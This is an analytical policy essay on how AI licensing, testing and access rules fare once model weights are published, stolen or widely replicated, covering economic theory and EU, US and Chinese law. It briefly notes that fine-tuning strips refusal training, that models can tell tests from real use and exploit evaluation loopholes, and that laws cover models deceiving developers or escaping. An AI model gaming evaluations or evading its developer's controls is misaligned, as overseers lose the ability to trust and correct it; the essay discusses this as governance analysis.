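# Open release, theft and spread of AI models: what is left of licensing, testing and access rules afterwards

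## What pre-deployment rules act on, and the three events that remove it

Much of AI governance consists of duties that a developer must meet before a model reaches the public, such as getting a licence, running safety tests, or restricting the model to a short list of approved users. These *pre-deployment rules* work on a model that somebody holds and could still withhold. Three kinds of event end that situation: the developer publishes the model for anyone to copy, someone steals or leaks it, or so many other developers reach the same capability that one developer's restraint changes little. Nobody can reverse any of them. Because the model is a file of numbers, what a government or company can still achieve afterwards depends on the properties of such a file.

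### Weights, hosted models and open-weight models

A modern AI model is a network of small computing units, and its response to an input depends on how strongly each unit acts on the next. These strengths are numbers called the model's *weights*. During training, a computer feeds the model enormous amounts of text or images, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. But the finished weights are a file, which costs almost nothing to copy. The weights of DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, take up about 1.3 terabytes (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, *Beyond Release*, 2025) and fit on an ordinary external hard disk.

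Whoever has a model's file still needs a machine to run it on, and for the largest models they may not have one. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which Solaiman and colleagues price at about $200,000, not counting servers. People without the hardware can rent it from a cloud company. A small version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, by contrast, runs on a personal computer.

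A *hosted model* stays on its developer's servers. Users reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API) and receive only its answers. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Some arrangements fall in between, such as an API that lets customers *fine-tune* a model (train it further on a small set of new examples) without receiving its weights. Control depends on whether someone else gets a copy of the weights. Most developers who release weights keep their training data and code private, so "open-weight" is a more accurate name than "open source".

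NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes three consequences of releasing a model's weights. Users can adapt the model beyond what the developer had in mind. The developer can no longer control users or see what they do. Users can also run the model on their own computers, which keeps a hospital's patient records on site but also leaves no outside record of a criminal's requests.

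### Safeguards around a model and safeguards in it

Developers of hosted models use *deployment-time safeguards*. Software screens requests and answers, staff look for patterns of abuse, and the company checks customers' identities and closes accounts. All of this happens on the host's machines. A developer can ship the same filters with an open-weight model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user who has the model can trivially switch them off.

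*In-model safeguards* travel with the weights. The most common is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Another is to leave hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Refusal training leaves the underlying capability in place, and a little fine-tuning can remove the refusals. An attacker cannot recover a capability the model never learned, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a user can supply the missing information through documents or a search tool while the model is running, and the model may then be able to use it.

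### Three families of rule and what they take for granted

*Licensing* requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. A 2023 proposal from Senator Blumenthal's office would have required companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body, which could audit them. Among the bills before the US Congress in December 2026, the MONITOR Act is closest to that design. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as barring the release of any advanced model without approval. *Testing* rules require evidence about what a model can do before anyone outside the company may use it. A draft bill called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to gather it.

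*Access limits* determine who gets a model and in what order. At the request of the US government, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a preview for a small group of trusted partners. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI launched it widely only after the administration consented in July 2026. The Chinese developer Z.AI also started with vetted security partners when it released GLM-5.3, then offered broader access and an API, but it finished by publishing the weights.

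These families of rules overlap in practice, since a licence usually requires a test, and the GPT-5.6 preview worked much like a licence, though it had no basis in statute. They also share four assumptions.

Pre-deployment rules act on three things. The first is an *identifiable holder*, to whom a regulator can address a licence, audit or order. In these proposals, the holder is a company with an office and lawyers. The second is *a moment before release*, when the model exists but the public does not yet have it. Without that period, a test can still produce knowledge, but a bad result can no longer keep the model from the public. The third is *exclusive possession*, because keeping a model from certain people protects against them only if they cannot get the same thing elsewhere.

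The fourth assumption, *the power to withdraw*, is easy to overlook because it usually goes unstated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use. This is tolerable with a hosted model, because the developer can correct a mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, and the company went back to the previous one. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If evaluators had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch. Tse and colleagues adapted a general risk-management framework to open-weight models and found that many of the framework's protocols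 assume the developer can withdraw a model, restrict access to it and monitor its use.

### Open release

Open release is the most visible of the three events. A known developer releases the model on a known date, usually with an announcement, and within hours there are copies on machines in many countries. A licensing or testing rule can fully govern the decision to release, but only once, before it happens. Afterwards, the developer no longer has exclusive possession of the model and cannot withdraw it. Most later holders cannot be identified, although the developer still can be.

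The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. The paper lists four options available to the developer of a closed model: detecting and disrupting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses come to light, controlling who has access, and withdrawing the model. Open release permanently ends all four. AISI ties the danger to the model's abilities, so losing these options creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse if the model has dangerous capabilities, but matters little if the model is weak.

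Hosting sites can still take a model down, which puts a real obstacle in front of casual users but does not affect copies that people have already made. Some releases also bypass such sites. According to NTIA, the French company Mistral published its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed to prevent control by any one party.

Open release also gives everyone the same access to a model. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers by skill and resources, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to groups with resources comparable to a developer's own team. A hosted service can try to tell these groups apart, but that is not possible when anyone can download the model. Skilled groups can also make misuse easier for others, because once they have stripped a model's safeguards and published the result, an unskilled user only has to download it.

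### Theft and leakage

Stolen weights may go to a single new holder, perhaps a state or a criminal group, with good reason to keep the theft secret. The developer continues to host the model and sees nothing unusual in its logs. Its deployment-time safeguards still apply to its customers, and it can still withdraw the service from them. But the developer no longer has exclusive possession of the weights, and no regulator can identify the new holder. Nobody had an opportunity to require a test from that holder before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves would lack the reputational, legal and commercial reasons that legitimate developers have for caution.

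Theft is often secret, so the public record is a poor guide to how common it is. The same report identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025, but thefts may have gone unnoticed or unadmitted. Legislators have begun to ask for disclosure. The FRONTIER Act, as summarized by Representative Trahan's office (2026), counts unauthorized access to weights as a critical safety incident, though a company can report only what it has detected.

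A leak can also turn into an open release within days. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its first Llama model on request, and a week later the weights were online for everyone. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites this as a failure of information security. The model had a holder, a moment of release and an access limit that rules could act on, but Meta lost the access limit through people it had admitted.

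### Spread of the capability

The third event happens gradually, as better chips and training methods lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance and more organisations can afford it. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024, according to figures that Bernardi and colleagues collect, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. *Distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is a shorter route because it transfers capability without access to the weights. In *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), Senator Schiff's office announced a bill to let companies share information about such copying.

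This affects the four assumptions unevenly. Each new developer holds its own model, has a moment before releasing it and can withdraw it, so a rule could in principle apply to every developer. But no developer has exclusive possession of the capability any more, so a single refusal no longer serves its purpose, since a user whom one company turns away can go to another. Identifying all the developers also becomes harder as their number grows. Bernardi and colleagues think that rules tied to a fixed level of capability would eventually have to cover individual citizens, which they call impractical and undesirable.

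The policy researcher Helen Toner makes the same point in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* with an imaginary history of the atomic bomb. Suppose that the amount of uranium needed for a small weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Toner thinks AI does develop this way, unlike real nuclear technology, because a task that once took a world-class computing cluster often runs on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

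### A lost model, a harm and a broken rule

After any of these events, other steps must still follow before damage occurs. Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to damage into five steps: a developer creates a capability, it diffuses to users, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes a first harm, and the harm leads to wider consequences. Their example is a criminal who has a model write deceptive emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The criminal may fail to learn the employees' names, the staff may recognise the fraud, or the criminal may steal files in which the company has planted false information. An irreversible event completes the second step. People can still intervene in the later steps through what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, defence and remedy, and many of those who can do so have never dealt with AI developers.

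It is also easy to confuse a rule that someone has broken with a rule that no longer has anything to act on. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports allegations that Chinese military users ignored the ban. If the allegations are true, those users broke a rule that still applied to them, and Meta could have sued with enough evidence and a court that had jurisdiction. Representative Lieu's office presents the AI Kill Switch Act as a way to guarantee that the largest developers can stop a system that malfunctions or escapes control. That duty has something to act on while the model runs on the developer's servers, but a developer cannot shut down a copy on a stranger's computer, even if it wants to comply. Better enforcement helps with the licence but not with the shutdown order, so a government that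 wants to deal with such copies needs a rule aimed at something else.

Toner separates frontier targets, which are policies about whichever models are most advanced at a given time, from fixed-capability targets, such as keeping novices from being able to attack a power grid. Publishing a model ends control over roughly that model's abilities. The stronger model that the same company finishes next year is still on its servers, so every pre-deployment rule can apply to it.

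Two complications blur this boundary. First, a model's capabilities can change after publication as users fine-tune it and attach new tools, and a later technique could make copies already in circulation much more dangerous. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge a model before release by the most that a well-resourced user could get out of it. Second, many officials consider a release's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what people can already do with available models and tools. Each release raises that baseline, so the next one looks like a small addition, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a series of acceptable increments can add up to a substantial total. One of these events may therefore weaken the case for applying the rules to the next model, even if they still cover it.

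### Seven goals

People defend pre-deployment rules for several purposes, and the rules can fail at some of these while still serving others. Seven of the purposes are worth considering separately.

1. **Keep a capability from those who would misuse it.** Access limits aim at this directly. Where they no longer hold, a *chokepoint* may serve instead, meaning a place other than the model where someone can still stop misuse: chips, cloud services, hosting sites, or the companies that make DNA to order.

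2. **See who uses it, and for what.** The host of a model has logs. For open weights, Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signs, such as modified versions on public sites and patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models, and concede that these do not close the gap.

3. **Correct or withdraw it.** This covers repairs as well as recalls. Developers of open-weight models can publish a repair, but its effect depends on strangers choosing to install it.

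4. **Give defenders time.** Between a capability's appearance in the best hosted models and its appearance in an open-weight model there is a *capability lag*, which AISI put at 4 to 7 months for hacking skills in mid-2026. Defenders who use the interval to repair software or stock medicines have a head start; Toner calls it an adaptation buffer. Delay lengthens it, and so does forecasting a capability earlier.

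5. **Punish misuse and compensate its victims.** A credible threat of punishment also works beforehand, as a deterrent. Who should pay when a stranger has altered the model is unsettled.

6. **Limit the damage.** Offline backups, staff who recognise fraudulent emails and rapid vaccine production all reduce what an attack achieves, whatever model the attacker used. Open release can even help here, because defenders may inspect a model and run it on their own systems, so that a policy which serves the first goal may cost something under this one.

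7. **Govern the next model.** This means keeping licences, tests and access limits in working order for systems that no one outside the developer has yet, including the security that stops them from leaving early.

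## Theory: when to act before a step that cannot be undone

A rule that holds back models delays most of the good that harmless ones could do. The rule is worth having only if the mistakes it prevents would do more harm than the delay. Economists worked out how to make this comparison decades before anyone published model weights. By their reasoning, an irreversible release can be worth delaying even when the model is probably safe.

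### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied decisions such as whether to build on wild land. An owner who leaves the land alone can still build next year, but one who builds cannot bring the wilderness back, even after learning that it was worth more than the building. Leaving the land alone therefore has a value beyond what the land yields today, because the owner can still act on what they learn later. Economists call this extra value *quasi-option value*. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

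The argument holds even for an owner who cares only about average results, and postponing a project can be the right choice even when its expected value is positive. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more as the three conditions for the argument.

An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to a model. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a finished model is dangerous. Publishing its weights gains society 10 if the model is safe and loses 100 if it is not. The expected value of publishing today is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. This is positive, so the release would pass a simple cost-benefit test.

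Now suppose the developer can wait one period while testers find out whether the model is dangerous. The delay uses up 1 of the 10 units of benefit. If the model is safe, the developer publishes it and society gains 9. If it is dangerous, the developer keeps it and society loses nothing. The expected value of waiting is 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, almost twice that of publishing today.

If the developer instead hosts the model and can withdraw it after a loss of 20, launching today is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, and waiting adds only 0.05.

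| Choice | If safe (95%) | If dangerous (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 10 | −100 | 4.5 |
| Wait, then publish only if safe | 9 | 0 | 8.55 |
| Launch as a hosted model now, withdraw if dangerous | 10 | −20 | 8.5 |

Waiting is generally worthwhile when the expected loss it avoids is larger than the expected benefit it gives up. With these figures, a test period is worthwhile for open weights once the chance of danger passes about 1%, but for the hosted model only once it passes about 4.8%. A government could therefore demand more testing before an open release than before a hosted launch without believing that open models are more likely to be dangerous. But if the delay gives up more than about 5.3, over half of the benefit, publishing today is the better choice.

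Real tests are imperfect. Tse and colleagues note that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. But even a poor test can be worth waiting for when the possible loss is large. If testers catch only one dangerous model in five and the developer publishes all the others, waiting is worth 4.55, still slightly more than publishing today. If they catch none, waiting is worth 3.55, which is less than publishing today.

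### When withholding cannot be undone either

Defenders of open weights can reply that the example assumes waiting is reversible, and the OECD warns in its guidance that the costs of a policy may be irreversible too. If a few companies control the best models for years, they may gain customers and political influence that a later open release would not take away. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the main potential benefits of open models include a lower risk of concentrated power and having more people who can find and repair flaws. Defences that depend on outsiders studying a model may never be developed if they never get the model.

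The same calculation can include this reply. If waiting carries a 10% chance of a lasting loss of 50, whether or not the model is dangerous, the value of waiting falls from 8.55 to 3.55, and publishing today becomes the better choice. So irreversibility does not automatically favour caution. The choice depends on how large and how likely each irreversible loss is.

The length of the delay matters a great deal, because a ban without an end date might settle who controls an industry, while three months of testing rarely will. Quasi-option value supports a delay only while somebody is learning from it, so it does not support withholding a model that nobody is testing. Hosting the model in the meantime lets the public use it and lets the developer learn from that use, but the developer still controls access, which worries people who fear concentrated power.

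Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, supports open weights but calls irreversibility the best argument for restricting them. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), he would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. A 5% chance of danger would not meet that standard, though it justifies waiting in the example. The two positions are compatible if longer restrictions require stronger evidence, so that a modest suspicion can justify a short test but a permanent block needs much more.

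### Making people pay for harm afterwards

A government could instead let developers publish models and make whoever causes harm pay for it, which gives people a reason to be careful. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared this approach with safety rules that apply in advance. He argued that regulation works better when the harm could exceed the injurer's assets, or when the injurer may escape a lawsuit. Liability works better when the people creating a risk understand it better than the regulator does. It also tends to have lower administrative costs, because courts act only after something has gone wrong, while regulators must check many activities that never hurt anyone.

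Shavell sets out the reasoning mathematically in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Someone spends an amount x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. The best x for society minimises x + p(x) × h, where h is the harm. But a person who expects a lawsuit with probability q, and who owns assets worth y, will choose the x that minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y). That person will take too little care unless a lawsuit is certain and they can pay for the harm in full.

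An anonymous user of downloaded weights is unlikely to be sued and unable to pay for large harms. Suppose the user has $50,000, could cause $10 million of harm, and has a one in ten chance of facing a lawsuit. The expected payment is $5,000, or one two-thousandth of the harm. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell 2008) explains that when injurers are hard to find, courts can in principle raise damages to make up for those who escape. In this example, that would mean a judgment of $100 million against someone who still has $50,000. Requiring people to hold a minimum amount of assets before they do something risky would not help either, since nobody checks the assets of a person who downloads a file. Prison can deter people without money, but only if the police can identify them.

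Information is the only condition that seems to favour liability, since users know better than any regulator what they are doing with a model. This argument holds for a hospital that adapts an open-weight model to summarise patient records, because the hospital understands the use, can be found and made to pay damages, and wants to avoid accidents. An attacker also understands the use but wants to cause harm. Shavell's model concerns accidents, so it probably overstates how much the threat of damages would influence an attacker.

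Shavell's conditions therefore favor prior regulation, and in his model regulation alone is best when q or y is low enough. But regulation in his model means that people must meet a standard before they may begin an activity, and no regulator can impose this on a stranger who already has the weights. The rule has to apply to someone the regulator can find and stop, which means the developer before publication and only someone at a chokepoint, such as a cloud company, afterwards.

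Developers are a more suitable target for liability because they are identifiable, have money and know their models well. Shavell finds that regulation and liability usually work best together for such parties. But even a large firm can cause more harm than it could pay for, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that AI harms are hard to trace to particular design choices because developers, application builders and users share responsibility. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes making commercial distributors, cloud providers and fine-tuning services liable for foreseeable harms from inadequate safeguards. This would add defendants who can pay, but it would miss people who obtain a model through file sharing and run it at home.

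In Shavell's model, prior regulation is less effective when the regulator cannot tell risky parties from harmless ones. The regulator must then set a single standard suited to the average risk, so harmless parties spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little. This is an argument for testing each AI model's abilities before deciding which duties apply to it.

### Many developers, one release

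The analysis so far assumes a single developer, but in practice several may be able to publish similar models, and any one of them can make the capability public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse groups in which each member can take a step that affects everyone, and does so if it seems good for the world. Some members overestimate the step's value and others underestimate it. If the step is in fact harmful, it is still taken whenever the most optimistic member wrongly judges it to be good.

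If each of n developers independently has a probability p of wrongly deciding to release, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With ten developers and a 5% chance for each, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With twenty developers it is about 64%. This risk exists even if no developer is reckless or greedy.

The formula assumes that developers' errors are independent, but in reality they are not, because developers read the same research and may use the same tests. The chance of a release would be 5% if all ten developers always made their mistakes together, and 50% if their mistakes never coincided. Shared tests therefore reduce the chance that somebody releases a dangerous model, but they also make it more likely that everyone overlooks the same danger.

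If 1,000 people have access to a model's weights and each has an independent 0.1% chance of passing them on, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. This is one reason an access limit gets weaker as the list of approved users grows.

Bostrom and colleagues offer several remedies. Developers can share their evidence before deciding. A developer who cannot consult the others can ask what releasing the model would be worth if everyone else had decided against it, because the developer's decision matters only in that case. In one version of their mathematical model, a group of two should act only if the estimated value of the step exceeds 0.54 standard deviations of the error, and a group of four only if it exceeds 1. Developers can also defer to a vote or a law. National laws leave the same problem between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of a release is the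 most likely to allow it.

The curse can also block releases that should go ahead. If ten agencies must all approve a release and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly blocking it, a beneficial model has about a 40% chance of being stopped. Bostrom and colleagues compare such cases to vetoes in the UN Security Council. A licensing system with many veto points could therefore block too many beneficial models, although a single refusal cannot stop a capability that developers elsewhere are free to publish.

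Another objection is that unilateral action has mostly turned out well in the past. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply published online, builds on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that many valuable steps came from individuals who defied their peers, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. But Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from some excess of unilateral action. A record of mostly good results is also weak evidence about rare disasters. In the example of the 5% risk, publishing at once turns out well 19 times out of 20, but waiting is still the better policy.

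### What a single release adds

Even a model with dangerous abilities may add little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) therefore argue that debates about open release should focus on marginal risk, the risk that open models add. In their six-step method, an analyst specifies the threat and who poses it, estimates the risk without open models, and describes existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could reduce it, and states the remaining assumptions and uncertainties.

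Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of misuse. In early 2024, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and run them on ordinary laptops and phones. The judgement about software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically, so it may not apply to the much stronger models of 2026.

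Kapoor and colleagues also used the method to examine seven studies of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies had not established how much open models added to the dangers, though the dangers could still be real. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations in 2026 still lack a systematic comparison with existing tools.

Judging a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available, avoids blaming it for old problems, but small increases add up. Suppose each new model raises the expected damage from misuse by 6%, and a regulator allows any increase below 10%. The regulator would allow every release, and after twelve of them the expected damage would have doubled. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and discusses comparing marginal risk with a level of risk that does not change with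 each release. In this example, the regulator could set a limit on total expected damage and refuse any release that would exceed it, however little that release adds.

The decision also depends on what release is compared with. Suppose two developers each hold a dangerous, unreleased model, and each argues that its own release would add nothing because the other will soon publish. Both arguments can look sound, but if both developers act on them, both models are released, even though neither developer would have defended release if it alone had such a model. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, would leave predictions about what others will publish out of the decision. They suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to make. The case is different when a model is already public, because refusing to publish an equal one will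 not bring it back.

A hosted model is an imperfect substitute for an open-weight model with the same abilities, because its host can still detect misuse and withdraw the model. Kapoor and colleagues rightly add that one should check how well the host's safeguards work before assuming that hosting is safer. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) extends this comparison by measuring how long withholding a model would delay each actor. A state that can train its own model may lose little time, while a criminal group without that ability may lose a lot, as may a small hospital's security team. A single figure for marginal risk would hide these differences.

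Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not determine whether to release a model. It does not weigh benefits against risks, account for what is lost by not releasing the model, or cover unforeseen dangers. The last omission matters most when a release cannot be undone.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Publishing can help people defend themselves as well as attack others. Computer security researchers have long dealt with this trade-off. When they find a flaw in a program, they usually warn its maker, wait for a fix and then publish the details. When OpenAI delayed the release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, both the company and its critics borrowed arguments from that practice. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced the model and published their version to show that delay was futile.

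Shevlane and Dafoe argue that lessons from software flaws do not automatically apply to AI. To judge how much publication helps attackers, they ask who could have obtained the knowledge anyway and who can use it. Publication most helps people who can apply a result but could not have produced it, and published weights are especially useful to those who cannot afford to train a model. Publishing GPT-2 could therefore have done harm even though some governments could build their own, because potential wrongdoers also include less capable actors.

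Publication helps defenders only if a remedy exists and can reach the people who need it. A software company can often write a repair within weeks and send it to users over the internet. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system, building by building. Some threats have no good remedy. For example, publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help people protect themselves from a nuclear explosion.

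Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which are harder to fix than software. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and it would be disruptive for everyone to stop. Automatic detection of fake voices might require monitoring private calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade detectors. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They leave out other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress, which could still outweigh the harm.

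Their analysis becomes more complicated for a general-purpose model, which may help with software repair, impersonation and biology at once. Disclosure might favour defenders in software repair and attackers in the other two. A developer who publishes the weights releases all of these abilities together, unless a safeguard built into the model can reliably remove some.

Even where repairs are possible, defenders need time to install them. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this as a game in which a developer can release a new model to everyone at once or to defenders first. If defenders get it first, they can start distributing repairs while attackers still use the previous generation. This head start is valuable because, in the game, a better model does not make people install repairs any faster. The paper applies the game to the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its stronger Mythos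 Preview, and finds that early access for defenders was the better choice at every delay cost it examined. A developer can give defenders this head start only while the model's weights remain private.

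## What laws and company policies say once weights are out

Delaying an irreversible release can be worthwhile, but only if someone has the authority to impose the delay. In Europe, the United States and China, that authority comes from statutes, export rules, a voluntary code and companies' own policies. Most of these give regulators more to do before a release than after it. Some also require less of a company once another company has released a model.

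### Recalling a model that people have copied

Of the European and American laws discussed here, only the EU's AI Act gives a regulator an explicit power to take a general-purpose model off the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, current to July 27, 2026, the Commission can request that a provider withdraw or recall a model, or restrict its supply. The Commission's AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments there, the Commission can make them binding.

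In ordinary product law, a withdrawal stops further sales, while a recall brings back goods that customers already have. A provider can do both with a hosted model by switching it off, but can only withdraw an open-weight model, by deleting the download page.

Theft leaves the European Commission in a similar position. The Commission's guidance on the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market, whether or not they charge for it. A thief who runs a stolen model privately does not place it on the market. The Commission could request that the original developer withdraw its hosted version, but paying customers would then lose access while the thief's copy kept running.

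The Act sets strict requirements for the most capable open models before their release. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless the model poses *systemic risk*, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign voluntarily and use to show compliance with the Act, sets out the duties in detail. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before placing such a model on the market. Their testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the likely misusers are. Their safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they plan to distribute the model. One example of a safeguard in the code is not offering the weights for download at first.

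After publishing a model, signatories must still report serious incidents and monitor how people use the model, for instance by watching software repositories, known malware and public forums. However, under the code, this monitoring lasts only until the model's "retirement" from the market. A developer that withdrew a dangerous open-weight model could therefore argue that it no longer had to look for misuse, even though every copy still worked. The Commission could prevent this by making continued monitoring one of the binding commitments.

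### State laws on stolen weights

California, New York and Illinois have passed closely related laws on advanced models. The California text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 elementary calculations, which few companies can afford. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish a transparency report, including a summary of their risk assessments, by the day they deploy a model. Publishing weights counts as deployment because the definition includes making a model available for copying. No official has to approve the release, and the duties in the Act give no one the power to order a model's withdrawal.

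The framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights", so this duty ends when the developer publishes them. If someone steals the weights first, the developer must tell the state only in certain cases. The law lists unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their removal, as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The law also requires a warning within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but again only if it is a critical safety incident. Two other kinds of critical safety incident might occasionally cover a theft without bodily injury: harm from a catastrophic risk, which can include a billion dollars of property damage, and a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls.

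New York first adopted a broader definition of a reportable incident than California's. An earlier text on the New York State Senate's website includes "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a model's weights. It required developers to report such an event if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The governor signed that law in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's wording, which applies only if there is death or bodily injury. From January 1, 2027, New York will give developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days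 in California.

Illinois followed with *SB0315*, whose engrossed text (the version one chamber sent to the other) contains the same condition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the enacted law's core requirements as substantially the same as those of the other two states. The Illinois law requires large developers to publish their frameworks from January 1, 2028.

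The injury condition excludes thefts that defenders still have time to prepare for, which are the ones where a report would be most useful. It is also hard for a developer to apply, since the company may never learn that its stolen weights contributed to an injury. Some condition is reasonable, because "unauthorized access" could include an employee opening a file without the right permission, and an office that received a report of every such lapse might overlook the serious ones. But New York's first version already dealt with this by requiring evidence of increased risk.

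Under the EU code, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach even if no one is injured. They have five days from learning that their model was involved. The AI Office expressly includes the *exfiltration* of weights, which means unauthorised access to them or their transfer out of secure storage. The code treats an escape by the model itself the same way.

The state laws place few obligations on anyone who obtains the weights later. California defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. Someone who downloads or steals a finished model and removes its refusals needs only a tiny fraction of that. The law counts the original training run toward a modified model's total, so one could argue that whoever modifies the model is covered, but the natural reading is that the person must have done the computing.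 New York requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them and to renew it whenever the ownership of a model changes. Neither stealing a model nor downloading a public copy transfers its ownership, so neither would require a new filing.

### Export controls and published weights

Export rules seem better suited to theft and release, because they control the movement of technology across borders. But US export rules do not cover technology that is already "published", meaning openly available to the public. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Chinese legal scholars think uploading weights to a site such as Hugging Face counts as publication under US law, and that Chinese open-weight models can therefore spread worldwide without any American barrier.

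In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models (listed as ECCN 4E091) to any country. The rule exempted published weights. The government rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect and has not replaced it. Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling model weights. China's draft export controls of October 2026 contain a similar exemption for technology that is already public.

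Requiring a licence to export a file that anyone abroad can already download would make little sense, so the rule exempted published weights. This exemption lets a company avoid the control by publishing its model. Under the rescinded rule, a company would have needed a licence to sell a closed model's weights to one foreign customer, but not to post them online for anyone, including adversaries, to download. An export rule with this exemption can govern private transfers, but a government that wants to stop publication needs a separate rule that covers the decision to publish.

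### How one release loosens another company's duties

These laws still apply after a capability spreads, but the spread can change what they require through clauses that compare a model with what is already available. The clearest example is the EU code's security commitment, which requires companies to protect their weights against theft and unauthorised release. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights the public can download. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), on the website of the evaluation group METR, repeats the exemption.

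The exemption makes sense, since a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free. If the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured for hacking skills held for capabilities in general, the exemption could let a company that launched a leading model in January stop protecting it before the end of August. By then the company would presumably have a stronger model, which the code would still require it to protect.

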